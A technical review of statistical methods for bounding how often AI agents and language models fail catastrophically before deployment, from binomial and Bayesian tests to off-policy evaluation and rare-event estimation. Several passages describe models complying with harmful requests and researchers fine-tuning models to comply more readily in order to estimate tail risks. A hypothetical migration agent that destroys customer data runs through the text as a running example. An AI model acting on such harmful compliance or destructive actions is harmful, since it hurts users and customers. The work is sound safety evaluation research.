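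The best choice depends on how often the developers expect their agent to fail. If they expect a failure probability near 0.1%, 59 runs are enough, and the test will rarely reject the agent. If they expect 1%, they should probably use 153 runs, unless runs are so expensive that they would rather risk a rejection. They have to choose the rule before testing begins, because extending the test whenever they see a failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

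### Tightness in robot studies

Vincent and colleagues checked these pass rates in experiments with simulated robots. For a four-legged robot that had to keep its body within a certain height range, they set a lenient gate, with a threshold of 30% and an error level of 20%. They generated 20 policies from random actions and tested each one 1,000 times, using ten fresh runs per test. The pass rates closely matched the binomial formula, and policies above the threshold passed less than 20% of the time.

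Ten runs distinguish poorly between good and bad policies. A policy that fails 20% of the time should pass this gate, but by the same formula it passes only 38% of ten-run tests. With 100 runs, it passes 91% of the time.

Planning a test also requires a measure of tightness. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, measure how far a lower bound on the probability of success falls below the true probability on average. This shortfall depends on the true probability, which is unknown, so they plan for the worst case. An evaluator can choose any two of the confidence level, the largest average shortfall and the number of runs, and calculate the third. For 50 runs at 95% confidence, the largest average shortfall is 11.8 percentage points.

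Their bound includes a random draw, which makes it slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson. They tested it on five simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, using policies trained on human demonstrations. For each task they changed the colour of an object or of the surroundings, computed 100 bounds, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 runs. The bounds averaged 8 to 12 percentage points below that rate, depending on the task, which was close to what the theory predicted. For each task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds held. The expected number was 95, and some scatter is normal with so few bounds.

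Another test used a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with another red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 when the other objects were not red. The lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, so a user who needs a 60% success rate could deploy the robot only in the second setting.

Expressed as a failure probability, the better result is an observed rate of 24% with an upper bound of 35.9%. That 12-point margin is tolerable when testing whether a robot succeeds more often than not, but it is more than twice the migration agent's 5% allowance. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate such policies with fewer than 50 runs. Even 50 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 5.8%, so no policy could pass a 5% gate with that many runs.

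### Failures too rare for random testing

Uesato and colleagues found that estimating a rare failure rate takes even more episodes than observing a single failure. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes to estimate their simulated humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while training the humanoid took about 300,000. For a simulated racing car, whose typical version crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, 11,000 were enough.

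The goal of another experiment was to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. By the end of the evaluation, 36 had never fallen. Every method gives the same upper bound to two versions with no falls in the same number of episodes, so the testers could only pick one of the 36 at random. Random testing had not identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes.

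Choosing the most recent version would not have solved the problem, because reliability did not improve steadily over training. To measure how reliable the versions were, the researchers ran 160,000 episodes of each. These 8 million episodes took 231 days of processor time, and two of the versions still had no falls. A company could hardly run that many tests on a physical robot. The researchers' solution was to concentrate the tests on starting positions where they expected falls.

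### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met the same limit decades earlier. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that a critical system on a civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

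Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. One failure is too little evidence to judge the failure rate reliably. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 30 billion hours without a failure.

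Testing time is less of an obstacle for software that performs occasional tasks. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. The migration agent is closer to this case because a company can run many trial migrations at once on copies of its servers. Running trials in parallel doesn't reduce the number needed, and someone still has to check each restored database.

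Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a military-style command and control system, whose developers removed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so runs of the old version of the migration agent do not count towards the clean record of a retrained one.

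Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, two or more will fail on the same execution about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers would first have to show that the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Joint failures can also be common enough to invalidate a reliability claim but too rare to appear in tests. If they occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely reveal none.

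A company that has a second AI agent check every migration will probably face the same difficulty, because testing the two agents separately does not show how often both overlook the same missing backup.

Road deaths are much more common than the failures aircraft engineers worry about, but still too rare to measure before a launch. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, take the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the threshold. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 12.5 years. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

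Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers also takes many miles, for the same reason that a 2% agent has trouble passing a 5% gate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives Kalra and Paddock's estimate for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing such a test. The paper criticises this and two manufacturers' estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is fair for small samples, but a fleet of this quality would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, enough for the curve to work tolerably well. The 275 million figure does not use the curve.

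*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver by the end of October 2023. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of 42 deaths per 100 million miles, 38 times the human rate. A few million miles can support a comparison of injury rates, because human drivers cause injuries about 70 times as often as deaths. But Waymo covered these miles while running a ride-hailing service. Much of the evidence about rare failures thus comes from deployment itself, too late to inform the decision to deploy.

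### Using prior evidence to test less

An evaluator usually knows something about an agent before testing it. The company may have deployed similar agents for years, or its engineers may have studied how this one handles backups. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, and the company may then need fewer runs.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach and found that it helped little at the reliability levels aircraft require. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Similarly, with a uniform prior on p, 59 clean migration runs give a 50% chance that the next 59 will also be clean. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours or begin with a strong belief in the system. In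 another of their examples, the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer must be nearly convinced before the test that the system will meet the target.

The result of a Bayesian analysis can depend on details of the prior that no expert can justify. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. In conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of this work, the expert gives a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.1%". The evaluator then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

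Let θ be the expert's credence that p is at most y, where y is below the threshold ε. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly y, where a clean record is least likely among the good values. It puts the rest just above ε, where a clean record is most likely among the bad ones. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr[p \le \varepsilon \mid n \text{ clean runs}] \ge \frac{\theta(1-y)^n}{\theta(1-y)^n + (1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

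Prior evidence can shorten a test or lengthen it. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that the migration agent is within the 5% threshold. The ordinary test needs 59 clean runs. An expert who is already 90% sure that p is at most 0.1% needs only 15, one who is 50% sure needs 59, and one who is 10% sure needs 103.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of runs needed by a constant factor. At a threshold of one in a billion, an expert with 90% credence that the failure probability is 50 times lower than the threshold would still need about 760 million clean runs, instead of 3 billion. The method can greatly reduce the testing needed for a 5% threshold, but testing to the aircraft threshold remains impractical unless the expert is nearly convinced beforehand that the policy meets it.

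The method uses conservative assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it does not test the 90% figure. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that can be used to judge it. If a development process has met its target in all n previous products, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90%, the company would need eight earlier agents, all with failure probabilities of at most 0.1%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free migrations per agent, or 24,000 in total. A start-up will not have this evidence, although a company with a long deployment history may.

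The new agent must also resemble the old ones in whatever made them safe. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and an agent built on a new language model may differ from its predecessors in ways its developers did not intend. The expert also must not count the same evidence twice, for example by basing the 90% partly on the 15 test runs.

If the prior is wrong, the shorter test offers little protection. An agent that destroys data in 5% of migrations has a 46% chance of completing 15 clean runs, but just under a 5% chance of completing 59. With the shorter test, the company relies mainly on its developers not to submit such an agent, and a regulator who doubts their record has good reason to insist on 59 runs.

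## Bounding the risk from data logged under another policy

The methods described above all require runs of the new policy. Sometimes nobody is allowed to run it until an evaluator has judged it safe. A hospital cannot try a new dosing policy on patients to find out whether it kills them, and the migration company may be unable to reproduce some customers' live traffic on copies of its servers. Both may have records of what an older policy did and how each case ended. Judging a new policy from such records is called off-policy evaluation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, added a confidence bound so that the result can support a deployment decision.

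### Reweighting the old runs

Suppose the old migration agent deleted the original database without checking the backup in 10% of migrations, and the new agent, which has never run, would do so in 2%. In a log of 1,000 migrations, the old agent skipped the check 100 times and lost the customer's data in 20 of those. The new agent would skip the check a fifth as often, so each logged loss counts as a fifth of a loss. The estimate for the new agent is 4 losses in 1,000 migrations, or 0.4%.

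For a task with T steps, let s_t be everything the agent has seen by step t, and a_t the action it then takes. The old policy takes that action with probability π₀(a_t | s_t) and the new one with probability π(a_t | s_t). The probability of a whole run is the product of these action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel when we divide the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. What remains is the importance weight,

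$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

With c equal to 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the new policy's failure probability is

$$p = \sum_{\text{runs}} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{run})\,c = \sum_{\text{runs}} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_0}(\text{run})\,w\,c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,c].$$

The average of wc over the logged runs is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take and that the mix of tasks has stayed the same. This method is importance sampling, applied to runs that the evaluator did not choose.

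The evaluator must know the probability the old policy gave each logged action, which is often a problem with AI agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a single log may mix several language models, prompts and agent versions.

### Why long tasks loosen the bound

Each logged run gives one independent value of wc, so the bounds for scores between 0 and 1 apply after rescaling. If the values lie between 0 and b, Hoeffding's margin becomes

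$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the new policy is up to twice as likely as the old one to take a given action, a run's importance weight can reach 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, after 20 steps. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 660 trillion logged runs for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The empirical Bernstein bound divides the range of the weights by n instead of √n, but it still requires at least 180 million runs.

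The inequalities are only part of the problem, because the log may contain very few runs that show what the new agent would do. Suppose each migration involves 20 choices between two commands. The old agent chose at random, and the new one always picks the first command. Only about one logged run in a million contains the new agent's 20 choices. That run has a weight of 2²⁰, and all the others have a weight of zero. The company would need a log of about 62 million migrations to find 59 such runs.

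If the new agent picks the first command only 60% of the time, the largest possible weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so its failure probability is at most about 38 times the old agent's. With no losses in n logged migrations, the old agent's failure probability is bounded at about 3/n. The new agent can therefore pass the 5% gate with about 2,300 logged migrations and no losses.

Even this modest difference becomes a problem in longer tasks. A common measure of how informative the log remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. For the 60% agent, it falls to about 46% of the logged runs after 20 choices and 0.04% after 200. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which studies agents that switch between language models partway through a task, predicts that the effective sample size will collapse over 50-step runs.

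The evaluator can instead weight each situation and action by the ratio of how often the learned policy reaches it to how often the logging policy does, which avoids multiplying ratios over the whole run. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach. The evaluator usually has to estimate these ratios from data, and an ordinary confidence bound does not account for errors in the estimates.

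### Truncated weights

Thomas and colleagues cap huge weights to limit their influence. Capping can only lower an average of non-negative values, so a cap on wc could make a dangerous policy look safe. They avoid this problem because they compute a lower bound on a policy's average return, which remains valid when the average is underestimated. The migration company can do the same by finding a lower bound on the probability of a run without a catastrophe, then subtracting it from 1 to get an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

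Let X = w(1 − c) for each logged run, and let Y be the smaller of X and a cap L. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p \le 1 - \bar{Y} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7L\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V is the sample variance of Y. This is the empirical Bernstein bound with the cap in place of the largest possible weight. The company must choose L without using the runs that go into the bound, and Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the data for this.

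One test of the method used a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The log contained 100,000 runs of 20 steps. The true average return had to lie between 0 and 1, but a single weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. With truncated weights the bound was 0.154, and the best cap was around 100.

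The drawback of truncation is that the bound treats all the weight above the cap as if it belonged to catastrophes. The runs that lose weight are those with the highest probability under the new policy relative to the old one. Lowering the cap discards more of this evidence, while raising it widens the margin. In the car experiment, the bound was 3.7 percentage points below the average. A gap of that size would use up about three quarters of the migration agent's 5% allowance before any data was lost.

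The method also needs large logs. Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from a large company's website data and compared two policies for choosing advertisements over 20 steps. The new policy averaged about 0.086 clicks per run and the old one 0.0765. They needed 2 million logged runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that many, but few companies will ever have logs of 2 million database migrations.

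### What is missing from the log

Suppose the new agent sometimes compresses a live database in place, which the old agent never did. No logged run shows how this ends, so the log is compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% for these migrations. The average of wc omits them, which amounts to counting them as harmless. More runs of the old agent would not help.

Thomas and colleagues prove in their appendix that the bound based on successful runs remains valid, because it counts every such migration as a catastrophe. If the new agent compresses databases in 6% of migrations, it cannot pass a 5% gate, however safe compression is. The company has to test the new action somewhere to get a more useful bound.

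A catastrophe that the old policy could have caused, but didn't, is also hard to bound. Every value of wc in the log is then zero, and so is the estimate. The evaluator can multiply the upper bound on the old policy's probability of catastrophe by the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 2²⁰, the result exceeds 100% until the log contains more than 3 million runs without a catastrophe. If the weights have no upper limit, as can happen when a robot chooses forces or angles from a continuous range, the zeros give no bound. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that even Bernstein bounds can hardly be applied to such weights.

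This problem is especially severe for agents that write text. Two language models rarely produce the same long command or message, so the old model assigns a probability near zero to most of the new one's actions.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to evaluate language models from another model's logged answers to 4,961 prompts. For a near-copy of the logging model, the effective sample size should have been close to 100% of the log, but it was 26% because the computed text probabilities were unreliable. For other models it was sometimes below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, yet the estimates then ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The effective sample size can be high even when the log lacks the kind of text the new model writes, because it measures only whether a few runs dominate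 the average. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh answers instead, except for short outputs or models that barely differ from the logging model.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) keeps the new policy close to an old one that already meets the risk limit. It caps the probability of each action at a multiple of the old policy's probability, then rescales. The old policy's data determine how large the multiple can be. The cap keeps the weights small, but the company deploys a more cautious policy than the one it trained. The guarantee also limits the risk only on average over possible logs, up to a small correction. An unlucky log can still lead to a policy over the limit, and the guarantee provides no δ that bounds the probability of this.

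### Training and testing on the same log

A company may also want to use the log to train the new policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh describe a procedure for doing both:

1. Choose the required performance and the error level δ.
2. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, preferably one that looks likely to pass the test.
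4. Use the test set once, to compute a confidence bound for that candidate.
5. Return the candidate if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise return "no solution found", and keep the old policy.

Algorithms with this kind of guarantee later became known as Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The probability that they return an unacceptable policy must be at most δ, but they do not have to find a good one.

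The customary 5% in this literature is δ, not the risk threshold ε. Thomas and colleagues set δ at 5% in their experiments and required the new policy to perform at least as well as the old one. A policy that passes such a test may fail far more than 5% of the time if the old policy did. For the migration gate, the company would instead require at least 95% of migrations to end without a catastrophe.

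The split is necessary because searching for a policy favours candidates that did well on the data by chance. If the company tested two bad policies on the same runs and returned either one that passed, its chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two. Repeating the whole procedure adds to the risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on this risk for k rounds from 2δ to kδ. Ten rounds at 5% could carry up to a 50% chance of at least one mistaken approval.

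Guaranteed bounds are often too loose to justify approving any policy, so practitioners tend to replace them with approximations. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which combines reweighting with a learned model of the outcomes, reports that practitioners usually use normal approximations. Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples the log many times to see how much the estimate varies. In the hill-climbing problem, Thomas and colleagues' guaranteed method could approve a better policy after 900 logged runs, while the bootstrap needed far fewer. Mistaken approvals stayed below 0.6% with every method they tried.

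That record gives little reason to trust the bootstrap for rare catastrophes. If none of the logged runs ends in a catastrophe, none of the resampled runs does either, so a bootstrap of wc gives an upper bound of zero, as the normal approximation does.

*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) used the bootstrap to decide when a policy still in training was ready to deploy. A version based on importance weights never detected that the new policy had become better than the old one, while versions that also used a learned model of the environment did. A deployment gate that relied on such a model would need it to predict catastrophes correctly, which is hard if its training data contains none.

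### The cost of splitting the data

Dividing the log leaves fewer runs for both training and testing. A policy may also look acceptable on one part and fail on the other because both are noisy. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, measured the effect of splitting with data from an experiment on text-message notifications. They searched 2,949 rules for deciding who should receive messages for one that would not reduce user retention or raise messaging costs by more than half. With about 12,000 records and a 10% error level, data splitting returned a new rule in at most 34% of simulations. Testing every rule on all the data, with a correction for the number of tests, did no better. Their method, safe noisy policy learning (SNPL), returned a new rule in 99.3% of simulations, with no mistaken approvals.

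SNPL uses every record for both selection and testing. It computes a confidence bound for each rule, adds random noise to the bound and to the passing threshold, and keeps a short list of the rules that pass. Because of the noise, changing any one record barely affects the probability that a rule is listed, so the list cannot depend much on chance patterns in the data. SNPL then recomputes the bounds for the listed rules at a stricter error level to account for the remaining dependence.

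The noise makes SNPL perform worse when good rules are easy to recognise. In a synthetic test with a clear signal and 2,500 rules, SNPL returned a new rule 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a method that split the data and used a quarter of it for selection. SNPL also requires the old policy to have given every action a known minimum probability. It applies only to single decisions, so the migration company could not use it to avoid the weights of a 200-command task.

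### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to the harmlessness of language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, starts from human judgements about which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. It uses these to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. It then trains the language model to increase its reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. Finally, the language model answers prompts held back from training, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the procedure returns "no solution found".

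HC-RLHF needs no importance weights because the candidate model itself answers the test prompts. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since a harmful answer during testing need not reach anyone. The method would not help a hospital that cannot try its dosing policy at all.

Chittepu and colleagues set the error level at 10% and reserved 4,000 data points for the safety test. In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was over the threshold. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% limit. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe model. In another experiment, with one run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, missed the two strictest.

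The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model, which may differ from the harm people would suffer. The cost model is fitted to comparisons between answers, and adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Many mild answers can also offset a few terrible ones in the average, and the safety test won't detect a kind of harm that the cost model doesn't measure. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the average cost in the test is normally distributed and that the prompts in use resemble those in training.

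To decide whether a policy is safe enough from catastrophic failures to deploy, a company could keep the split and replace the cost with a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer is catastrophic. If 4,000 independent prompts produced no catastrophic answers and the verdicts were correct, the upper bound on the failure probability would be about 0.06% at the same 90% confidence.

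## Estimating failures too rare to sample

An upper bound of 0.06% is far below a 5% threshold, but a company whose agent performs a million tasks a year may care about failures that happen once in a million tasks. Ruling out that failure rate by plain testing takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Researchers have looked for ways to provoke rare failures and then calculate how often they would occur in ordinary use. Some of these methods estimate a probability of one in a hundred million from about a thousand samples. But a deployment gate requires an upper bound, which is much harder to get from so few samples.

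### Testing where failures are likely

The previous section used importance sampling to reweight runs that an older policy had already made. A tester who can run the new policy herself can choose difficult tasks more often than they occur in practice. She draws the tasks from a distribution that statisticians call the proposal.

Let P(x) be the share of task x in deployment, Q(x) its share in the proposal, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails catastrophically on it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

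$$p = \sum_x P(x)f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The tester draws n tasks from Q, runs the policy on each, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where c is the run's score. Over many repetitions this estimate averages exactly p, provided that Q gives some chance to every task on which the policy can fail.

Any such proposal gives an unbiased estimate, but some give much lower variance than others. The variance depends on Q only through the average of w²c, which is the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x). Uesato and colleagues show that this sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), which follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

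Suppose the migration agent destroys the data in 40% of migrations whose backups are on the same storage as the live database, and in 0.01% of all others. If shared-storage migrations make up 1% of the mix, p is 0.41%. The best proposal devotes 39% of the tests to them and reaches the same accuracy as plain testing with about a seventeenth of the runs. Without the square root, 98% of the tests would go to shared storage, and the tester would learn little about the remaining migrations.

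In this example the tester controls only the task. If she could also control everything that happens during a run, the best proposal would sample only catastrophic runs, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But building that proposal requires already knowing p.

Nor does the tester know f(x), so Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they use failures from earlier in its training, when it was weaker. Their procedure has four steps:

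1. Draw a task from the deployment mix.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent on the accepted task. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. At the end, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f(x) over the deployment mix, which costs little to compute because it requires no runs.

Estimating the simulated humanoid's failure probability took 15,000 runs, while random testing needed 510,000 for the same accuracy. For the racing car, it took 750 runs instead of 11,000. To find a single failure, the testers repeatedly picked the riskiest of 10,000 starting positions according to the predictor, and a typical humanoid fell after about 33 runs instead of 110,000.

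The predictor can be wrong by a constant factor without affecting the proposal, since only the relative risk of different tasks matters. But it must identify the tasks on which the finished agent fails. An early version of the migration agent might lose data by mistyping commands, while the finished version types them correctly but relies on a backup it has not opened. A predictor trained on the typing errors would direct the tests to the wrong migrations.

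Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often underestimate the risk if the predictor underrates some failures. They expect the opposite error to be more common, because weaker agents fail more often. They also suggest running plain tests alongside the estimator and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. To check the humanoid results, they ran 20 million random episodes, and a company able to run that many would not need the estimator.

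### Provoking rare answers from language models

A language model may give a harmful answer to a prompt that it has refused a thousand times, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

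One method for estimating how often a model answers a given request harmfully uses a proposal made by altering the model to comply more readily. It samples answers from the altered model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

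Across the requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also left out the requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, where an error in the proposal would be hardest to notice.

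An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the risk from similar requests. Non-adversarial rewording by another model often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The lower figure comes from 1,000 samples and is far too small to check, so part of the increase may be estimation error. To decide on deployment, an evaluator must average over the requests that users will send, but Angell and colleagues leave modelling ordinary users to future work.

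Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They train the proposal for each event they want to study, making the event more common while penalising changes to the model's other behaviour. The need for both follows from their formula for the variance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right].$$

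Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that contain the event. D measures how much the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it preserves them. Heavily training a model to produce the event raises r, but the model then tends to favor the easiest way of producing the event, which raises D.

Their tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were harmless, such as the word "Sorceress" appearing in a story that begins "Once upon a time". They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step, so an ordinary story helps to measure the chance of "Sorceress" even if the word never appears. There is no similar shortcut for measuring the chance that a model deletes a database.

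In outputs of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Plain sampling needed about 92 million samples. Even counting the training of the proposal, the method reduced computation by a factor of more than 800. The savings were smaller for complicated events, reaching at most a factor of 11 when three given words had to appear in any order. For a fairly common event, with a probability of 0.26%, training the proposal made the method use about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling.

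Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so a telecom operator who receives a policy as a sealed program could not use either.

### Splitting a rare event into nested ones

An evaluator can also break a rare catastrophe into a sequence of less rare events, each contained in the one before. For the migration agent, she might count how many intact copies of the customer's data remain at the worst moment of each run. Suppose the number falls to two or fewer in 10% of migrations. In 10% of those it falls to one or zero, and in 5% of those it reaches zero. The probability of losing every copy is then

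$$0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.0005,$$

or 0.05%. In 3,000 ordinary test runs, she would expect one or two catastrophes. If she instead spends 1,000 runs on each factor, she expects 100, 100 and 50 of the events she is counting. With independent runs, the typical error of her estimate falls from about 80% of the true value to about 20%.

Runs that start from a rare situation are hard to get. In a simulator, the tester can save the state of the agent and the servers whenever the number of copies falls to two, then restart from that state many times with fresh randomness. Runs that share a starting point resemble each other, so the real error is larger than 20%.

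*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the prompts that a model receives. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The paper studies excessively long answers and repetitive ones. For length, RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting only those whose answers are at least as long as the shortest answer among the 100, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each step multiplies the probability estimate by 0.1.

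For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs after three steps were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final 1,000 prompts produced at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 test prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how common these behaviours are in deployment. RareTrap uses a second language model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts instead of drawing prompts from real use. The safety filter in front of Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The choice of second model can also change the results greatly. One Nemotron model gave excessively long answers to 55% of the prompts when it served as its own second model, but to 0.9% when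 a small Qwen model was used instead. A fixed set of prompts still allows comparisons between models. With the small Qwen model, the estimated rate of answers of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The paper compares RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings, and the averages agreed within the sampling error. It claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered, and it notes that ties, such as many answers of exactly the same length, can bias the estimates.

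Splitting also needs a score that rises as a run approaches catastrophe. Answer length is such a score, but many failures have no obvious equivalent. An agent might delete all four copies of the data with one command, so counting the intact copies would give no warning. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the probability that the current state eventually leads to catastrophe. At the start of a run, that probability is p itself, so computing the score is as hard as the original problem.

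### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

When failures are too rare to sample, an evaluator can measure more common ones and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) for the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query makes a model show an undesired behaviour. They measure it for a set of evaluation queries and forecast the highest value among the much larger number of queries in deployment.

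If F(t) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, and the n deployment queries are independent draws, then

$$\Pr[\text{the riskiest query exceeds } t] = 1 - F(t)^n.$$

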